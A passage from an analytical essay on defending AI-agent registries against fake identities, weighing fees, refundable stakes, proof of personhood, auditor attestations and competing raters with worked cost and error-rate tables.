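4. **Uncoordinated vouching.** Honest vouchers can fail too, if they test newcomers at different times. One weak computer can present a different identity to each group of *q* honest participants, and each group will vouch for the one it tested. With 3,000 honest participants and *q* = 3, that makes 1,000 false identities.

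To rule this out, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every newcomer at the same time, and each newcomer would need more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. An open registry cannot meet these conditions because its publishers range from hobbyists with laptops to companies with data centres, and they join whenever they like.

The argument applies only to systems that count identities, so it doesn't rule out decentralising other functions. AGNTCY's digests detect an altered record no matter who stores it. AgentValve limits the money at risk instead of counting agents, and blockchains give participants influence in proportion to their computing power or money. But average ratings, limits on listings per publisher and votes to hide a skill all depend on knowing whether identities belong to different parties.

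Douceur also pointed out that a system may rely on a central authority implicitly. For example, a network that ties identities to internet addresses relies on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses and domain names. ANS makes this reliance explicit by building on DNS.

### A flat fee

A fee is the simplest defence because it makes every extra identity cost money. For example, a registry might charge $10 per listing per year.

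| Publisher | Listings | Yearly income per listing | Total income | Total fee | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 | $8 | $8 | $10 | −$2 |
| Mass spammer | 1,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $10,000 | −$9,500 |
| Password thief | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The fee stops the spammer and would probably deter most of the empty registrations on ERC-8004. But it also drives out the hobbyist, and the thief still keeps half the original profit. A fee above $20 would stop the thief too, but it would also exclude every honest publisher who earns less than that per listing, because a fee screens publishers by income rather than honesty.

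The registry could make each publisher's first listing free. This would help the hobbyist, but the thief could open 1,000 accounts with one listing each and pay nothing. The exemption works only if somebody can tell that the accounts belong to one person, which is the same problem Douceur described.

Whoever sets the fee decides how much income a publisher needs to afford it. If a blockchain contract collects the fee automatically, at least nobody can turn away a particular publisher who pays.

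### Stakes, people and firms

A refundable stake is easier on honest publishers. At 5% interest, locking up $100 costs them $5 a year, though the stake still keeps out anyone who cannot spare $100. As with the stakes proposed for ERC-8004 reviewers, someone has to judge disputes, and whoever does so gains the power to decide who stays. Raskar and colleagues leave open whether NANDA should use stakes, and ask how it could do so without "exclusionary gatekeeping".

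Another option is to require proof that a person is responsible for each agent, and to limit the number of listings per person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding each agent's actions to a responsible human. It assumes that attackers can register new agent identities at negligible cost, so a per-person limit depends heavily on how people identify themselves. The paper allows for existing logins or simple decentralised identifiers, which are names that people create from their own cryptographic keys. Logins give their provider the power to decide who is admitted, and keys alone don't enforce the limit because one person can create any number of them.

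Checking passports or faces would be stricter, but it would exclude people who lack accepted documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and it would give whoever runs the checks the power of admission. People could also rent out their identities. If 1,000 people each rented theirs out for $5, the thief in the example could use the free first listings and still make $15,000.

A registry could instead accept attestations from known firms, such as auditors. This favours established companies, which often need audits anyway, and keeps out many individuals and new businesses. The auditors gain power over publishers, and whoever decides which auditors the registry accepts gains power over both. An attestation is also only as reliable as its issuer. Ramil and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a trusted issuer could have it certify an agent whose model has been secretly replaced.

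### Can competing raters limit a gatekeeper?

Defenders of these designs can reply that a gatekeeper has little power if buyers can turn to another. ANS lets any number of firms read its log and publish competing scores, much as MCP subregistries can make different selections from the same catalogue. ERC-8004 also leaves scoring to outside raters. Such competition works only if records are portable, switching is easy, and buyers can tell good raters from bad ones.

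ANS partly meets the first condition. Every rater can see the same registration history, and a publisher that changes registration authority can keep a reputation tied to its domain. But the log does not contain records of the payments and disputes that show how an agent behaves. A marketplace that keeps those records private can produce better scores than any newcomer.

Switching depends on the buyer's software. In the planned version of ANS with several registration authorities, the developer software would download a list of approved authorities from a central "Federation Registry". Whoever maintains that list would decide which authorities most buyers accept. Web certificates already work similarly, since many organisations issue them but a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust.

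How buyers combine ratings also affects which agents they accept. Raskar and colleagues suggest that a buyer could require at least two independent audits. Suppose two raters each wrongly approve 10% of bad agents and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. A buyer who requires both to approve would accept only 1% of bad agents but reject 19% of good ones.

| Buyer's rule | Bad agents accepted | Good agents rejected |
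|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 1% |

If two raters must both approve an agent, buyers get more protection, but publishers face two gatekeepers instead of one. If approval from either rater is enough, a publisher can get round an unfair one, but a fraudster can also get round a careful one. The second rater changes little under either rule if both use the same faulty data, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

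Buyers also need a way to judge the raters. Groundmark, a proposal described by Domain Brief, has no central registration authority but requires identity services to disclose how they check an agent's operator. Disclosure helps an expert compare methods, but a buyer agent would learn more from a record of how often each rater's approved agents later failed, though someone would have to collect it. Without such a record, sellers who choose and pay their own raters will tend to prefer lenient ones.

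Competition is riskier for proof of personhood than for ratings. If five issuers each allow one identity per person but do not compare their records, the same person can get five identities. To prevent this, the issuers have to share a list of everyone they have admitted, and that shared list is a logically central authority.
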